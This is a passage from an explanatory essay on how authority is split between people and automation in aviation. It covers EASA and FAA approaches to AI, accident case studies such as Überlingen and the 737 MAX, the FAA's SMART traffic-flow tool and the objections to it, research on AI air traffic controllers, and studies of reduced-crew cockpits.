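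By September 2026, EASA had not turned this framework into binding rules. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, appeared on 10 November 2025 in response to the European Union's AI Act. It sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics in systems that assist people or work with them. Public comments closed in March, but EASA had not published its responses by 10 September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal is to apply the standards to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026.

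In June 2026, EASA also published a draft of its next concept paper, which covers level 3 for the first time. Level 3 systems would allow operations in which the person is somewhere else or absent altogether (EASA, 2026). mefby's blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) describes two kinds of oversight in the draft: remote oversight, in which a person steps in only after an alert, and delegated oversight, in which an independent system imitates a watchful person. Delegated oversight might catch many errors, and EASA intends it to satisfy the AI Act's requirement for human oversight. But nobody could change what happens during the flight, so it would not be human control in the sense used here.

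The FAA avoids describing AI as a partner. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first published in 2024, argues that AI cannot be a co-pilot. Pilots who thought of it that way might try to reason with it or expect it to fail as a person would. AI may control some functions but "is not accountable for anything". When a machine takes over people's work, responsibility shifts from the operator to the designer. The FAA plans to start with lower-risk uses and to treat AI that stays fixed after training separately from AI that keeps learning in service.

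This dispute is partly about words, since both agencies want people to know who is responsible. But words affect what pilots expect. A pilot who hears that a "virtual co-pilot" is monitoring the fuel may assume it would notice anything a human colleague would.

The FAA also classifies individual tasks, where EASA classifies whole systems. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) has four categories:

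- Assistive automation helps the pilot perform a task.
- Supervised automation performs the task while the pilot watches, ready to take over.
- Alternative automation needs no watching while it operates, but the pilot must do the task in conditions it cannot handle.
- Autonomous automation leaves the pilot no means of doing the task.

The FAA requires autonomous automation to behave appropriately in "all possible operational conditions" because nobody can step in. But it also notes that pilots have traditionally handled situations designers did not anticipate, which becomes difficult or impossible once the pilots' tasks are autonomous.

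### Conflicting orders at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was working two positions while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual warning that would have shown the conflict on the radar screen. The controller noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. The two aircraft collided 43 seconds later.

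Seven seconds later, TCAS II told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out the instruction to climb, and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated the order to descend. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

The Tupolev's captain had final authority, and the controls were working. But the crew had about half a minute to choose between two orders, and they did not know that the Boeing was also descending. The controller did not know what instructions either crew had received from TCAS II. When the Boeing's pilots reported their descent, 13 seconds before the collision, he was busy with another aircraft. Only the two TCAS II units had exchanged information about which way each aircraft should go.

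German investigators blamed the controller's late intervention and the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending. They also found that the rules for using TCAS II were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operating manual described the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, and TCAS as an additional aid. Seventeen months earlier, two Japanese airliners had narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller's order instead of the TCAS instruction.

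In 2003 ICAO made clear that pilots should follow TCAS II, the collision avoidance system, even when a controller orders something different. The rule exists because TCAS II coordinates the two aircraft, not because the computer is always right. Its plan works best if both crews follow it, and if one crew acts on its own judgement, the other crew's correct response can become dangerous. People still hold authority in the sense that they wrote the rule in advance, when they had time to think.

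### False sensor data on Qantas 72 and the 737 MAX

Giving authority to a computer is riskier when its information is wrong. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 with 315 people on board was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia. One of the three units that supply data about the aircraft's motion began to send false values, including brief spikes in the data for angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The flight control computers pushed the nose down as though the aircraft were about to stall.

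The captain pulled back on the control stick, but the aircraft did not respond at first. It pitched down to 8.4 degrees below the horizon and lost 650 feet. A smaller dive followed a few minutes later. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, many when they hit the ceiling. The crew could not tell what had caused the dives or whether another would follow, so they diverted to the nearest suitable airport and landed safely.

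A flaw in the program that compares sensor data can produce a wrong answer even when the data come from three sources. The Airbus computers compared data from all three units and ignored a brief spike by using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But if a second spike arrived just as that period ended, the software could accept it as real. Australian investigators knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours.

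The captain was in command of the flight but briefly could not control the aircraft's pitch. The National Research Council explained in 1997 that pilots of the related A320 cannot override certain limits without switching off flight control computers, whereas pilots of the Boeing 777 can exceed its "soft" limits. Neither design is safer in every case. The Airbus protections helped to keep US Airways 1549 from stalling, and a pilot who can always override such protections can also do so by mistake.

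In principle, pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX could overrule the software that caused two crashes. The software, MCAS, moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack was too high. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time, so a false reading from that sensor could activate it. It could then move the stabiliser for about nine seconds, stop when a pilot countered it with the trim switches, and start again five seconds after the pilot released them.

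On 29 October 2018, the captain of Lion Air 610 countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. The flight lasted about 11 minutes, so the crew had far more time than the crew at Überlingen. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and the crew also had to deal with several other false warnings. The day before, a different crew, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, had encountered the same fault on the same aircraft and switched off the stabiliser's electric motor.

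After the Lion Air crash, Boeing reminded pilots that they could switch off the motor that moves the stabiliser. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines 302 did this when MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down. By then, the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. They switched the motor back on, MCAS moved the stabiliser again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board. This crew had authority and more information than the Lion Air crew, but they could not physically correct the problem in time.

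Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react to an unwanted stabiliser movement within about four seconds. In effect, the company made pilots the backup for a single sensor without checking whether they could do that job while multiple alarms were going off. The redesigned MCAS compares readings from both sensors, acts only once for each event and leaves pilots enough control to raise the nose by pulling back on the column.

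### When software takes control to avoid the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter also moves the controls without the pilot's approval, and it has saved lives. It predicts the path the aircraft would take during a recovery and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the pilot has not pulled up by almost the last possible moment, it rolls the wings level and raises the nose.

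Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns or concentrate so much on a target that they don't notice they are flying towards the ground. Crashes in which an undamaged aircraft flies into the ground account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). *Auto GCAS*, by the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an earlier count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014.

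These counts do not measure how often the system acted needlessly, but individual cases can be convincing. Jackman (2016), in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*, describes a video of the fourth confirmed save. The unconscious pilot could not have approved a suggestion or vetoed an action. At level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the aircraft would have crashed while the computer waited for approval.

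The designers limited the system's authority in several ways. According to Air Combat Command, the US Air Force command in charge of fighters, it should act only when a ground collision is otherwise imminent. Defence Blog notes that a conscious pilot can override it. The system also has a simple goal, to avoid hitting the ground, which pilots almost always share even when they may have a good reason to fly very low.

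A simple calculation shows when a machine should be allowed to act without permission. Let q be the chance that the danger is real when the machine is about to act, and h the chance that the pilot would deal with a real danger unaided. Let w be the average harm from a needless intervention, as a share of the harm from the accident. If the machine always succeeds when the danger is real, letting it act reduces the expected harm when

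q × (1 − h) > (1 − q) × w

Suppose a ground collision system has good data and a needless pull-up is nearly harmless. With q = 0.9, h = 0.5 and w = 0.001, the benefit is 0.45 and the harm is 0.0001. Suppose instead that software pushes the nose down based on one unreliable sensor, in a situation that pilots usually handle well. With q = 0.1, h = 0.9 and w = 0.1, the benefit is 0.01 and the harm is 0.09, nine times as large. These numbers are invented, but the contrast resembles the one between Auto GCAS and the original MCAS.

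An override changes the result only if people can use it. If pilots stop 95% of the harmful interventions in the second example, w falls to 0.005 and the harm to 0.0045, which is less than the benefit. If they stop only half, the harm is 0.045 and the software still does more harm than good. The case for MCAS therefore depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would react within four seconds.

When time is short, there is more reason to let the machine act, because the pilot is less likely to deal with the danger unaided. But the pilot also has less chance to stop the machine's mistakes. A machine that must act within seconds therefore needs to have better sensor data, or to fail more safely, than one whose advice people can consider for several minutes.

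### Reasons for human control other than performance

All of this assumes the aim is to prevent as much harm as possible. People also defend human control for reasons that would still apply if machines performed better.

Some argue for human control on legal grounds. US rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over it, so an airline cannot simply hand the role to a program, though legislators could change those rules. The responsible person doesn't have to be on board. The FAA's standards put human responsibility first even for uncrewed aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *AI Cannot Replace Human Responsibility In Aviation*.

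The need for accountability does not depend on any particular law. After an accident, the victims' families want somebody to explain what happened, accept blame if it is due and put things right. A program cannot do this in the way a person can. This is a good reason to hold some person or organisation responsible for every automated decision, but that could be the captain, the airline, the manufacturer or the regulator that approved the system.

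It can be hard to hold any individual in a large organisation to account. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a US criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one person, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. A captain is easier to identify than the hundreds of people who design and approve a program. This may be why the public finds a captain's responsibility reassuring, but it is not a reason to think that the captain caused an accident.

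Passengers may also refuse to fly without a person in charge. If they understand the risks and still prefer a human captain, an airline that ignores them makes a decision about their lives without their consent. This argument depends on what people want, which may change. People under the flight path also face some of the risk, even though they did not choose to fly.

The evidence on consent is limited. Aviation professionals surveyed by EASA rated their acceptance of eight hypothetical uses of AI at an average of 4.4 out of 7, according to Airport Industry-News' *EASA Releases Research Survey on AI Ethics in Aviation*. Their main concerns included accountability and the limits of AI's performance, and EASA adds that they worried about losing their own skills. Professionals know more about flying than most passengers, but they also have jobs at stake. EASA planned to survey the general public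 in 2026 on whether people accept AI that makes decisions and whether operators must be able to intervene at any time, according to money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?* (2026).

Unlike airline pilots, military pilots may have to decide whether to release a weapon and kill people. Many philosophers and lawyers think a person should make that decision even if a machine would identify targets more accurately. On this view, somebody who understands what it means to die must judge whether the killing is justified, because leaving that judgement to a program treats the victims as objects to sort.

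Critics reply that the victims have a stronger interest in staying alive than in who decides. If a machine killed fewer civilians, insisting on a human decision would lead to more civilian deaths. A pilot who approves a target from a list in a few seconds may not weigh the person's life either. The moral argument therefore supports human control mainly when the person has time to judge. It also has little bearing on functions such as holding an airliner level, which involve no decision to kill.

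US policy has addressed both moral concerns and AI performance. A 2024 framework under the *National Security Memorandum on AI* barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people responsible for those estimates. Testing can show whether the estimates are accurate, but not how many civilian deaths a military target justifies.

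### Blame without the means to act

When organisations keep a person in place mainly so that someone is responsible, that person can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. Elish's examples include Air France 447, whose crew had to take over from the autopilot without warning.

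The Überlingen collision shows how blame can fall on the person closest to an accident. In February 2004, before investigators had published their report, a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed the air traffic controller. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company, three of them managers, of negligent homicide. The controller had made an error, but others had tolerated one person working the night shift alone and had allowed maintenance work to remove some of the usual safeguards.

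This objection does not apply to every supervisor of a machine. A pilot who ignores a clear warning for several minutes while the controls are working has had a fair chance to act. When the supervisor had no such chance, the responsibility may instead belong to the people who designed the role, chose the staffing or approved the equipment.

The FAA's 2025 framework requires designers to decide what role the pilot will have and to make sure that a qualified pilot can perform it. Designers could test this in a simulator by causing a failure the pilot is expected to correct, without warning and with the usual alarms and distractions, and measuring how many ordinary crews correct it in time. If most crews cannot, writing "the pilot must intervene" in the manual does not make the aircraft safer. The designers then have to change the machine or accept that they, not the pilot, will be responsible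 for what it does.

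## Air traffic: machines plan the flow, people separate the aircraft

Flow managers usually have hours to question a computer's advice, while controllers have minutes at most. Since September 2026, the FAA has used AI to help plan the flow of traffic and has left controllers to separate aircraft. "Humans will separate airplanes," said Nick Daniels, president of the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, as quoted in AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*.

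### How a SMART recommendation reaches a control centre

On 22 June 2026, the FAA announced a contract with the software company Air Space Intelligence for two linked systems. The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) describes both. Flow Management Data and Services will balance traffic against capacity at the Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia, which manages traffic flow nationwide. SMART, short for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories, will use the same data to adjust schedules and routes before aircraft depart. *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the contract is worth $875 million over 12 years.

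SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and the number of controllers on duty. Staff often had to collect such information from several screens and spreadsheets. The software looks for places where demand will exceed capacity. Daleo writes in *FAA’s AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* that officials hope it will eventually predict conditions up to six months ahead.

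Three groups of people handle a SMART recommendation before it affects a flight. Specialists at a SMART centre in Washington review the data and send proposals to the Command Center, which passes them to the control facilities concerned. Local managers there decide whether to act on them (Pope, 2026, *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*). SMART sends nothing to the aircraft. It can suggest a change but cannot carry one out, which places it at level 4 at most on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale of automation.

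The FAA began using SMART on 21 September for flights at the three main Washington-area airports. On 10 November, it extended SMART to the airspace of all 22 en route centres, which control traffic between airports. By then, according to FAA figures reported in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026), SMART had helped staff reroute 180 flights, saving an average of about 10 minutes and just under 80 gallons of fuel per flight. The total saving was 30 hours of flying and about 14,000 gallons.

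The 180 flights over 50 days average fewer than four a day. Specialists and managers can examine that many proposals carefully, but they might not if SMART produced hundreds a day. The FAA's figures do not include how many recommendations managers rejected. If they rejected none, either the advice was excellent or nobody was really checking it. The savings cover only rerouted flights, so they do not show whether other flights lost time to make room.

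### Five years of the same company's software at Alaska Airlines

Alaska Airlines, which operates about 1,500 flights a day, has used Flyways, an earlier tool from Air Space Intelligence, since 2021. According to *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026), Flyways predicts traffic, wind and weather along each route and suggests alternatives, and the dispatcher picks one. Dispatchers were sceptical at first, and their managers had to convince them that the software would not "run rogue", but they accepted it fairly quickly once they saw results.

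Alaska credits Flyways with saving about a million gallons of fuel a year, along with tens of thousands of flying hours. These two numbers are hard to reconcile. The FAA's figures for SMART work out to 480 gallons of fuel saved per flying hour saved, and at that rate a million gallons corresponds to only about 2,100 hours. The hours may cover several years, or some flights may have burned extra fuel to save time. Both numbers come from a satisfied customer, with no comparison to similar flights that dispatchers planned without the software.

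Sceptics quoted by Rose doubt that a tool for airline dispatchers can scale up to the entire US airspace. Fairness may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. An airline's dispatcher can treat other companies' flights as fixed and look for the best route around them. A national planner has to choose between airlines, because a gap in the traffic given to one flight is no longer available to another. Somebody has to decide what counts as fair, and the tool's good record at one airline is little help with that decision.

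### Objections from Congress and the airlines

Airlines for America, the airlines' trade association, welcomed the contract in June, but its members seem to have been less comfortable by September. Three days before the launch, Politico published an article titled *Inside airlines' panic as FAA pushed new AI tool*. More than two dozen members of Congress cited the article in a letter of 9 October (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). The letter quotes airline officials' view that SMART was not yet "ready to immediately transform flight operations".

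The lawmakers asked the FAA to pause SMART. They had seen no safety evaluation, and several sources had told them that frontline staff learned of the launch only days beforehand or not at all. They also raised automation bias, in which people, especially overworked ones, rely too much on a computer's recommendations. Federal guidance classes AI in traffic control systems as "high-impact" and requires testing before use, an independently reviewed impact assessment and operator training. The lawmakers asked whether the FAA had classed SMART as high-impact and, if not, why.

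Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy replied that SMART was essentially "dumb AI" and that controllers would always control the airspace. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford had already spoken to one critic, Representative Don Beyer. Beyer said the conversation had eased some of his worries, but he still signed the letter a week later.

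Duffy had promised "a slow roll into the airspace" (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy*), and the lawmakers understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any national use of the system. The FAA expanded its use nationwide on day 50 and did not address their questions about testing and training in its announcement. On 24 November, 24 House Democrats wrote again to ask for proof that the FAA had validated the system, and they wanted an answer by 30 November (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*).

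Their letter also mentioned a nationwide ground stop on 13 November, three days after the expansion. The FAA blamed a telecommunications failure and ruled out SMART as the cause because the platform does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. That is a good reason to rule it out, but it does not show whether SMART's advice is sound.

A more serious doubt is whether staff can refuse the advice. Controllers can choose to heed or ignore SMART's recommendations, according to The New York Times, as quoted in *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control* (Klawans, 2026). But local managers accept or reject those recommendations, and one question in the October letter is whether a controller can still override one that a manager has accepted. In a hearing transcript from the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), a senator describes a whistleblower's complaint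 about an older tool that sequences aircraft. The whistleblower said that FAA leaders had told controllers at Potomac TRACON, which handles approaches to the Washington airports, to use the tool at all times, even when they judged it unsafe. According to the senator, the person who objected lost their duties. This is one side of a dispute, but if it is true, those controllers lacked the authority to refuse the tool even though they had the skill and information to do so.

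In *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence*, Ogozalek and Pawlyk (2026) report that one participant in the FAA's AI effort said it was not focused on "safety critical functions". Flow planning is safer to automate than separation, but it still affects safety because flow limits keep controllers from having more aircraft than they can handle. For example, if a sector usually holds 12 aircraft and can hold at most 15, better predictions might let planners keep it at 15 all afternoon. The controller would then have 105 pairs of aircraft to keep apart instead of 66, and no spare capacity if something unexpected happened.

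### Machines that separate aircraft

Separating aircraft is mostly routine work that involves large amounts of data, and software already does part of it in some control centres. Since 2011, controllers at the main British en route centre have used iFACTS, which predicts flight paths up to 18 minutes ahead and highlights possible conflicts, but the controllers still decide what to do about them.

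In simulations during the late 2000s, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center let software detect conflicts and work out solutions while controllers handled up to three times the normal traffic. Controllers could manage that much traffic with the automation but not by hand. This is evidence that machines can separate aircraft, but if an airspace carries more aircraft than controllers can handle by hand, they cannot take over when the software fails.

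Later programs learned to separate aircraft by trial and error. In *Autonomous Air Traffic Controller* (2019), Marc Brittain and Peng Wei trained simulated aircraft to avoid one another by changing speed along fixed routes. In very dense traffic, the aircraft resolved 99.97% of conflicts where routes crossed and all conflicts where routes merged. If a control centre had 1,000 conflicts a day, a failure rate of 0.03% would mean a loss of separation about every three days. A real system would have other defences, but it would also have to handle wind, storms and pilots who mishear instructions.

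Language models can do some of this work too. In *Automatic Control With Human-Like Reasoning* (2024), Justas Andriuškevičius and Junzi Sun connected language models to a traffic simulator and let them look up notes on earlier conflicts. The best configuration solved all but one of 120 conflicts, some of which involved four aircraft. With a sample of that size, the true failure rate could still be about 4%, but current models are much stronger than those tested.

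Both experiments mainly measured whether aircraft stayed apart. A controller also has to deliver aircraft to the next sector at the right height, avoid needless turns and leave a safety margin in case something goes wrong. Project Bluebird tests AI agents against these wider standards. It is a partnership of the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the company that runs most of Britain's en route air traffic control.

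The team built a digital twin of the airspace over England, a simulation fed with real traffic data. A statistical model varies aircraft performance, such as climb rate, as much as it varies in real traffic, so an agent cannot rely on exact predictions. The simulation can run up to 200 times faster than real time, so an agent can work through a year of traffic in less than two days.

*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, by Ben Carvell and colleagues from the project, describes testing the agents on simulator exercises from the regulated course that trainee controllers take. Instructors who assess trainees also assess the agents. They can mark an agent down for a plan that keeps aircraft apart but would not work on a busy day, a flaw that an automatic count of conflicts would miss.

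Passing such an exam would be weaker evidence of competence for a machine than for a trainee. Examiners can assume that a person who handles the test exercises will also understand a pilot who reports smoke in the cabin, but they can't assume this of an agent. Even human trainees who pass the basic course still have to qualify on real sectors, with an experienced controller beside them, before they work alone. The project plans to gather more evidence next through a shadow trial, in which an agent receives live traffic and makes decisions that nobody sends to the aircraft, so researchers can compare them with the controller's.

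EUROCONTROL's centre at Maastricht has taken a different approach, dividing the work of separating aircraft between machines and controllers. It has been developing ARGOS, a system intended to handle simple traffic with little help so that controllers can concentrate on complicated traffic. This closely follows the comparison rule, so Bainbridge's objection applies. Controllers would be left with the hardest traffic and get less routine practice.

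### Whether controllers take a machine's advice

A program that proposes good solutions is no use if controllers reject them. The European project MUFASA tested whether controllers prefer advice that resembles their own way of working. Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst had 16 working controllers solve conflicts in a simulator and recorded each one's solutions. Later, the same controllers faced the same conflicts again, this time with advice they believed came from a computer.

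The advice came from controllers, not a computer. Sometimes it was the controller's own earlier solution, and sometimes a colleague's solution that took a different approach to the same conflict. The researchers had rotated the sectors and changed the names so that the controllers would not recognise the traffic.

Controllers accepted their own solutions more often than their colleagues', rated them higher and responded to them faster. But they rejected their own solutions about a quarter of the time, so a controller who turns down advice hasn't necessarily found anything wrong with it. Most conflicts have several adequate solutions, and the same controller may prefer different ones on different days, or may distrust computers.

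The follow-up project, MAHALO, used real machine learning. The researchers trained a model on each controller's past decisions so that its advice could match that person's style. They compared this personal advice with advice based on the group's average and advice optimised without regard to style, and also varied how much the display explained. More than 30 controllers in Italy and Sweden took part. This time, personal advice had no consistent advantage, and fuller explanations did not reliably make controllers more willing to accept advice. Controllers' reactions depended partly on how much space they liked to leave between aircraft and how much the machine left.

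A machine that perfectly matched a controller's style would propose only what the controller was about to do, which would save a few seconds but catch no mistakes. Its advice is most valuable when it differs from the controller's plan, but that is also when controllers are most likely to refuse it. A designer could address this by having the machine match the controller's style in ordinary conflicts and depart from it only when the controller's usual solution would be unsafe.

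### Why the line falls at separation

Daniels has used the comparison rule to defend the present division of work. He told NPR (2026) that technology which "handles more of the routine" leaves controllers more time for "the critical". But much of separation is routine, and checking every pair of aircraft is a calculation that machines do very well. Flow planning takes much judgement about uncertain forecasts and competing airlines. If comparative strength alone decided who did each task, machines would do more of the separating and perhaps less of the planning.

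*Air traffic control isn’t the place for AI, aviation CEO says* (Higgins, 2025) quotes an executive who would "never really give the full reins to a computer". The reason given is that air traffic control is too complex for AI to react quickly enough. That reason is weak, because speed is one of the few advantages of machines that hardly anyone disputes. A better reason is that nobody has shown how a program would behave in a situation unlike anything in its training.

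The time available to recover from an error explains more of this division of work. If SMART sends too many flights towards a sector, managers may have hours to notice, and controllers can still refuse the extra aircraft or put them in holding patterns, so the usual result is delay. But if a program clears an airliner to the wrong height and another is approaching head-on from 37 miles away, each flying at 480 knots, the two will be within five miles of each other in two minutes. The FAA can therefore learn from SMART's mistakes while it is in use, but it would have to find nearly all of a separation program's mistakes before putting it into use.

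The time left to recover from a mistake does not fully explain which decisions people keep, because TCAS II, the onboard collision avoidance system, makes the decisions that leave the least time. People accept this because no controller could act fast enough and because the task is narrow enough to test in millions of simulated encounters. Ordinary separation is slow enough for controllers to handle and too varied to test as thoroughly.

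Separation also stays with controllers for institutional reasons. Controllers give most instructions by voice, so a separation program would need either a data link to every aircraft or speech that pilots can trust. Someone would also have to answer for its errors. Daniels also said that humans "will be responsible for human lives", a claim about responsibility that better software would not refute. The United States is short of controllers too, and a union that accepted automated separation during a shortage might not get the jobs back.

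These explanations predict different things. If people still separate aircraft because of recovery time and lack of proof, machines should take over more of that work as shadow trials accumulate, starting with quiet sectors at night where aircraft are far apart. If the reason is acceptance, people could keep the work for decades however well the agents perform.

### A thunderstorm closes a route

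Suppose forecasters expect a line of thunderstorms to close a western route into Washington from 3 p.m. to 5 p.m. tomorrow. The table shows whether software, a person or both handle each decision under current US practice. "Both" means software proposes or warns and a person decides.

| When | Decision | Who makes it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day before | How long to expect the route to stay closed | Both | Weather models give probabilities, and flow managers choose what to plan for |
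| That morning | Whether to reroute flights or hold them on the ground | Both | SMART can recommend changes, and managers decide with the airlines |
| Hours before departure | Which take-off time each held flight gets | Machine | Software applies the rules once managers have imposed the plan |
| Before departure | Which route to fly and how much fuel to carry | Both | Software suggests routes, and the dispatcher and captain agree on one |
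| 20 minutes from the storm | How to keep rerouted aircraft apart | Both | Software warns of conflicts, and the controller resolves them |
| 10 minutes from the storm | How far to stay from the clouds | Person | The pilot looks at the weather radar and out of the window |
| Moments later | Whether the pilot may turn | Person | The controller checks the surrounding traffic |
| The last 35 seconds before a possible collision | Whether to climb or descend | Machine | TCAS II issues an instruction, and the pilot flies it |

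The decision made the day before matters more than it seems to. Say the western route normally carries 30 flights an hour and another route has room for 15 more. During the closure, 15 flights an hour have to wait, so 30 are waiting by 5 p.m. If the western route then reopens at 36 flights an hour and the other route still takes its extra 15, the queue shrinks by 21 flights an hour and clears in just under an hour and a half. The total delay across all flights is about 51 hours.

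If managers plan for the storm to pass at 4.30 and it does, the total delay is only about 29 hours. But if it stays until 5, 18 aircraft arrive at a closed route and have to circle, divert or fit in elsewhere. Software can calculate both outcomes instantly and estimate how likely each is. It cannot determine how many circling aircraft managers should accept to save 22 hours of delay. That depends on how busy the controllers will be and how much risk the managers are willing to take.

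A pilot might ask the controller for a 20-degree left turn to avoid a cloud. After 60 miles, or seven and a half minutes at 480 knots, the aircraft would be 20.5 miles off its route. If a parallel route runs 25 miles to the left, the aircraft would be 4.5 miles from that route, and closer than the five-mile minimum to any aircraft passing along it at the same height. The controller has to notice this while talking to a dozen other pilots. A computer could check the turn against all the traffic within a second and display the latest point at which the aircraft must turn back.

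Of the decisions in the table that people now make alone, approving a pilot's request to turn is probably the best one to share with a machine. The program would only check the controller's answer, so the controller could keep the authority to approve the turn and would stay in practice. A controller may also know things that are missing from the program's data. When one pilot turns left around a cloud, the next five will probably ask for the same turn, and an experienced controller starts making room before they call.

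## The flight deck: two pilots, one or none

Long-haul airliners of the 1950s often carried five people in the cockpit: two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. As radios, navigation systems and engine monitoring improved, airlines eliminated the last three jobs. US pilots' unions fought to keep a third crew member until 1981, when a presidential task force concluded that two pilots could safely fly the new generation of airliners. Manufacturers have since proposed reduced-crew operation, in which fewer than two pilots are at the controls for some or all of a flight.

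European rules still require two pilots at the controls of every airline jet and every other airliner with more than nine passenger seats, according to EASA. US rules also require two pilots on large passenger and cargo aircraft, as ALPA points out in a paper against single-pilot airliners.

### What the second pilot adds

The comparison rule, which gives each function to the better performer, cannot explain why a second pilot is valuable. Both pilots have similar training, and neither has to be better than the other at flying, calculating or inventing.

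| What the second pilot does | Example | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the work | Talks to controllers while the other pilot flies | Spare attention and another pair of hands |
| Checks the other pilot | Notices a wrong altitude setting or a poor choice of airport | Calculation for the altitude, judgement for the airport |
| Helps in an emergency | Looks for the cause of a failure while the other pilot keeps control | Mostly known procedures, and creativity when none fits |
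| Takes over | Lands after the other pilot collapses | Ordinary skill, in someone who is still well |

Most of the benefit of a second pilot comes from the fact that two people seldom fail in the same way at the same time. Creativity matters only in rare emergencies, and calculation covers only part of the checking. If a pilot makes a dangerous mistake on 1 flight in 1,000 and an equally able colleague catches 90% of such mistakes, only 1 flight in 10,000 has an uncorrected mistake. The benefit shrinks when something misleads both pilots, as the wrong fuel gauges did on Tuninter Flight 1153.

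A machine could catch some mistakes better than a second pilot, because it doesn't get tired when the crew does or share their training. But its designers have to define those mistakes beforehand. Software can easily compare an altitude setting with a controller's instruction if it receives both. It is much harder to write a program that notices when a pilot has chosen the wrong airport for a sick passenger.

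### A hydraulic leak with two pilots and with one

NASA and the FAA tested how much difference a second pilot makes. In the experiment, described in Kramer, Etherington and colleagues' *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, 36 pilots from five airlines flew a Boeing 737-800 simulator from Denver to Albuquerque. On some flights, two pilots stayed at the controls. On others, the captain was resting, unable to see or hear the cockpit, and came back two minutes after an alert. On the rest, one pilot flew alone throughout.

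The paper covers one of the experiment's six kinds of failure, a leak that emptied one of the aircraft's three hydraulic systems shortly before the descent. The other two systems could still move all the flight controls, but the leak could disconnect the autopilot, and pilots had to lower the landing gear manually. Six flights took place in each arrangement, and all 18 landed safely at Albuquerque.

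Two-pilot crews took 0.9 minutes on average to start the right checklist. First officers whose captain had been resting and pilots flying alone took about three times as long. Most of the first officers' delay came from the two-minute wait for the captain, because only one of the six started the checklist before the captain returned. Pilots flying alone had to fly by hand at first while they found the checklist.

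Two of the lone pilots lost track of what the aircraft was doing. A captain who meant to hold altitude selected the wrong autopilot mode, and the aircraft lost almost 2,000 feet in 20 seconds. A first officer spent nearly ten minutes on the checklist without flying by hand or switching on the autopilot that still worked, and the aircraft descended 12,000 feet in that time. The controller had already cleared the descent, but the pilot was not expecting it.

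Having a second pilot did not prevent every error. One returning captain assumed that the first officer had completed the opening steps of the checklist, and so missed two of them. One missed step was to switch off the hydraulic pumps, one of which could have overheated and caught fire if left on.

Pilots who flew alone during the leak rated their workload at 53 out of 100 on average, compared with 29 and 35 in the other two arrangements. With so few flights, this difference was not statistically significant. Workload ratings also did not differ significantly between normal flights and flights with the leak, but safety ratings did. On a scale from 1 (completely acceptable) to 7 (completely unacceptable), pilots who handled the leak alone gave safety a median rating of 5, while those with a colleague found it acceptable. A pilot can feel only moderately busy and still consider the situation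 unsafe. One of the lone pilots complained of having "nobody to fly the airplane or monitor the systems".

Some of these problems arose because the cockpit was built for two. The same pilot had to unstrap to lower the landing gear, for example, which a designer could easily fix. Kramer and colleagues conclude that smaller crews would need a significant redesign and much more help from automation, but they do not rule them out as unsafe. They also warn that the leak was a fairly easy test, because the crews were close to their destination and did not need to divert. The leak also had a checklist, so the experiment shows the value of a second person's attention in a known emergency but provides little evidence about creativity.

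### Europe's study of one pilot in cruise

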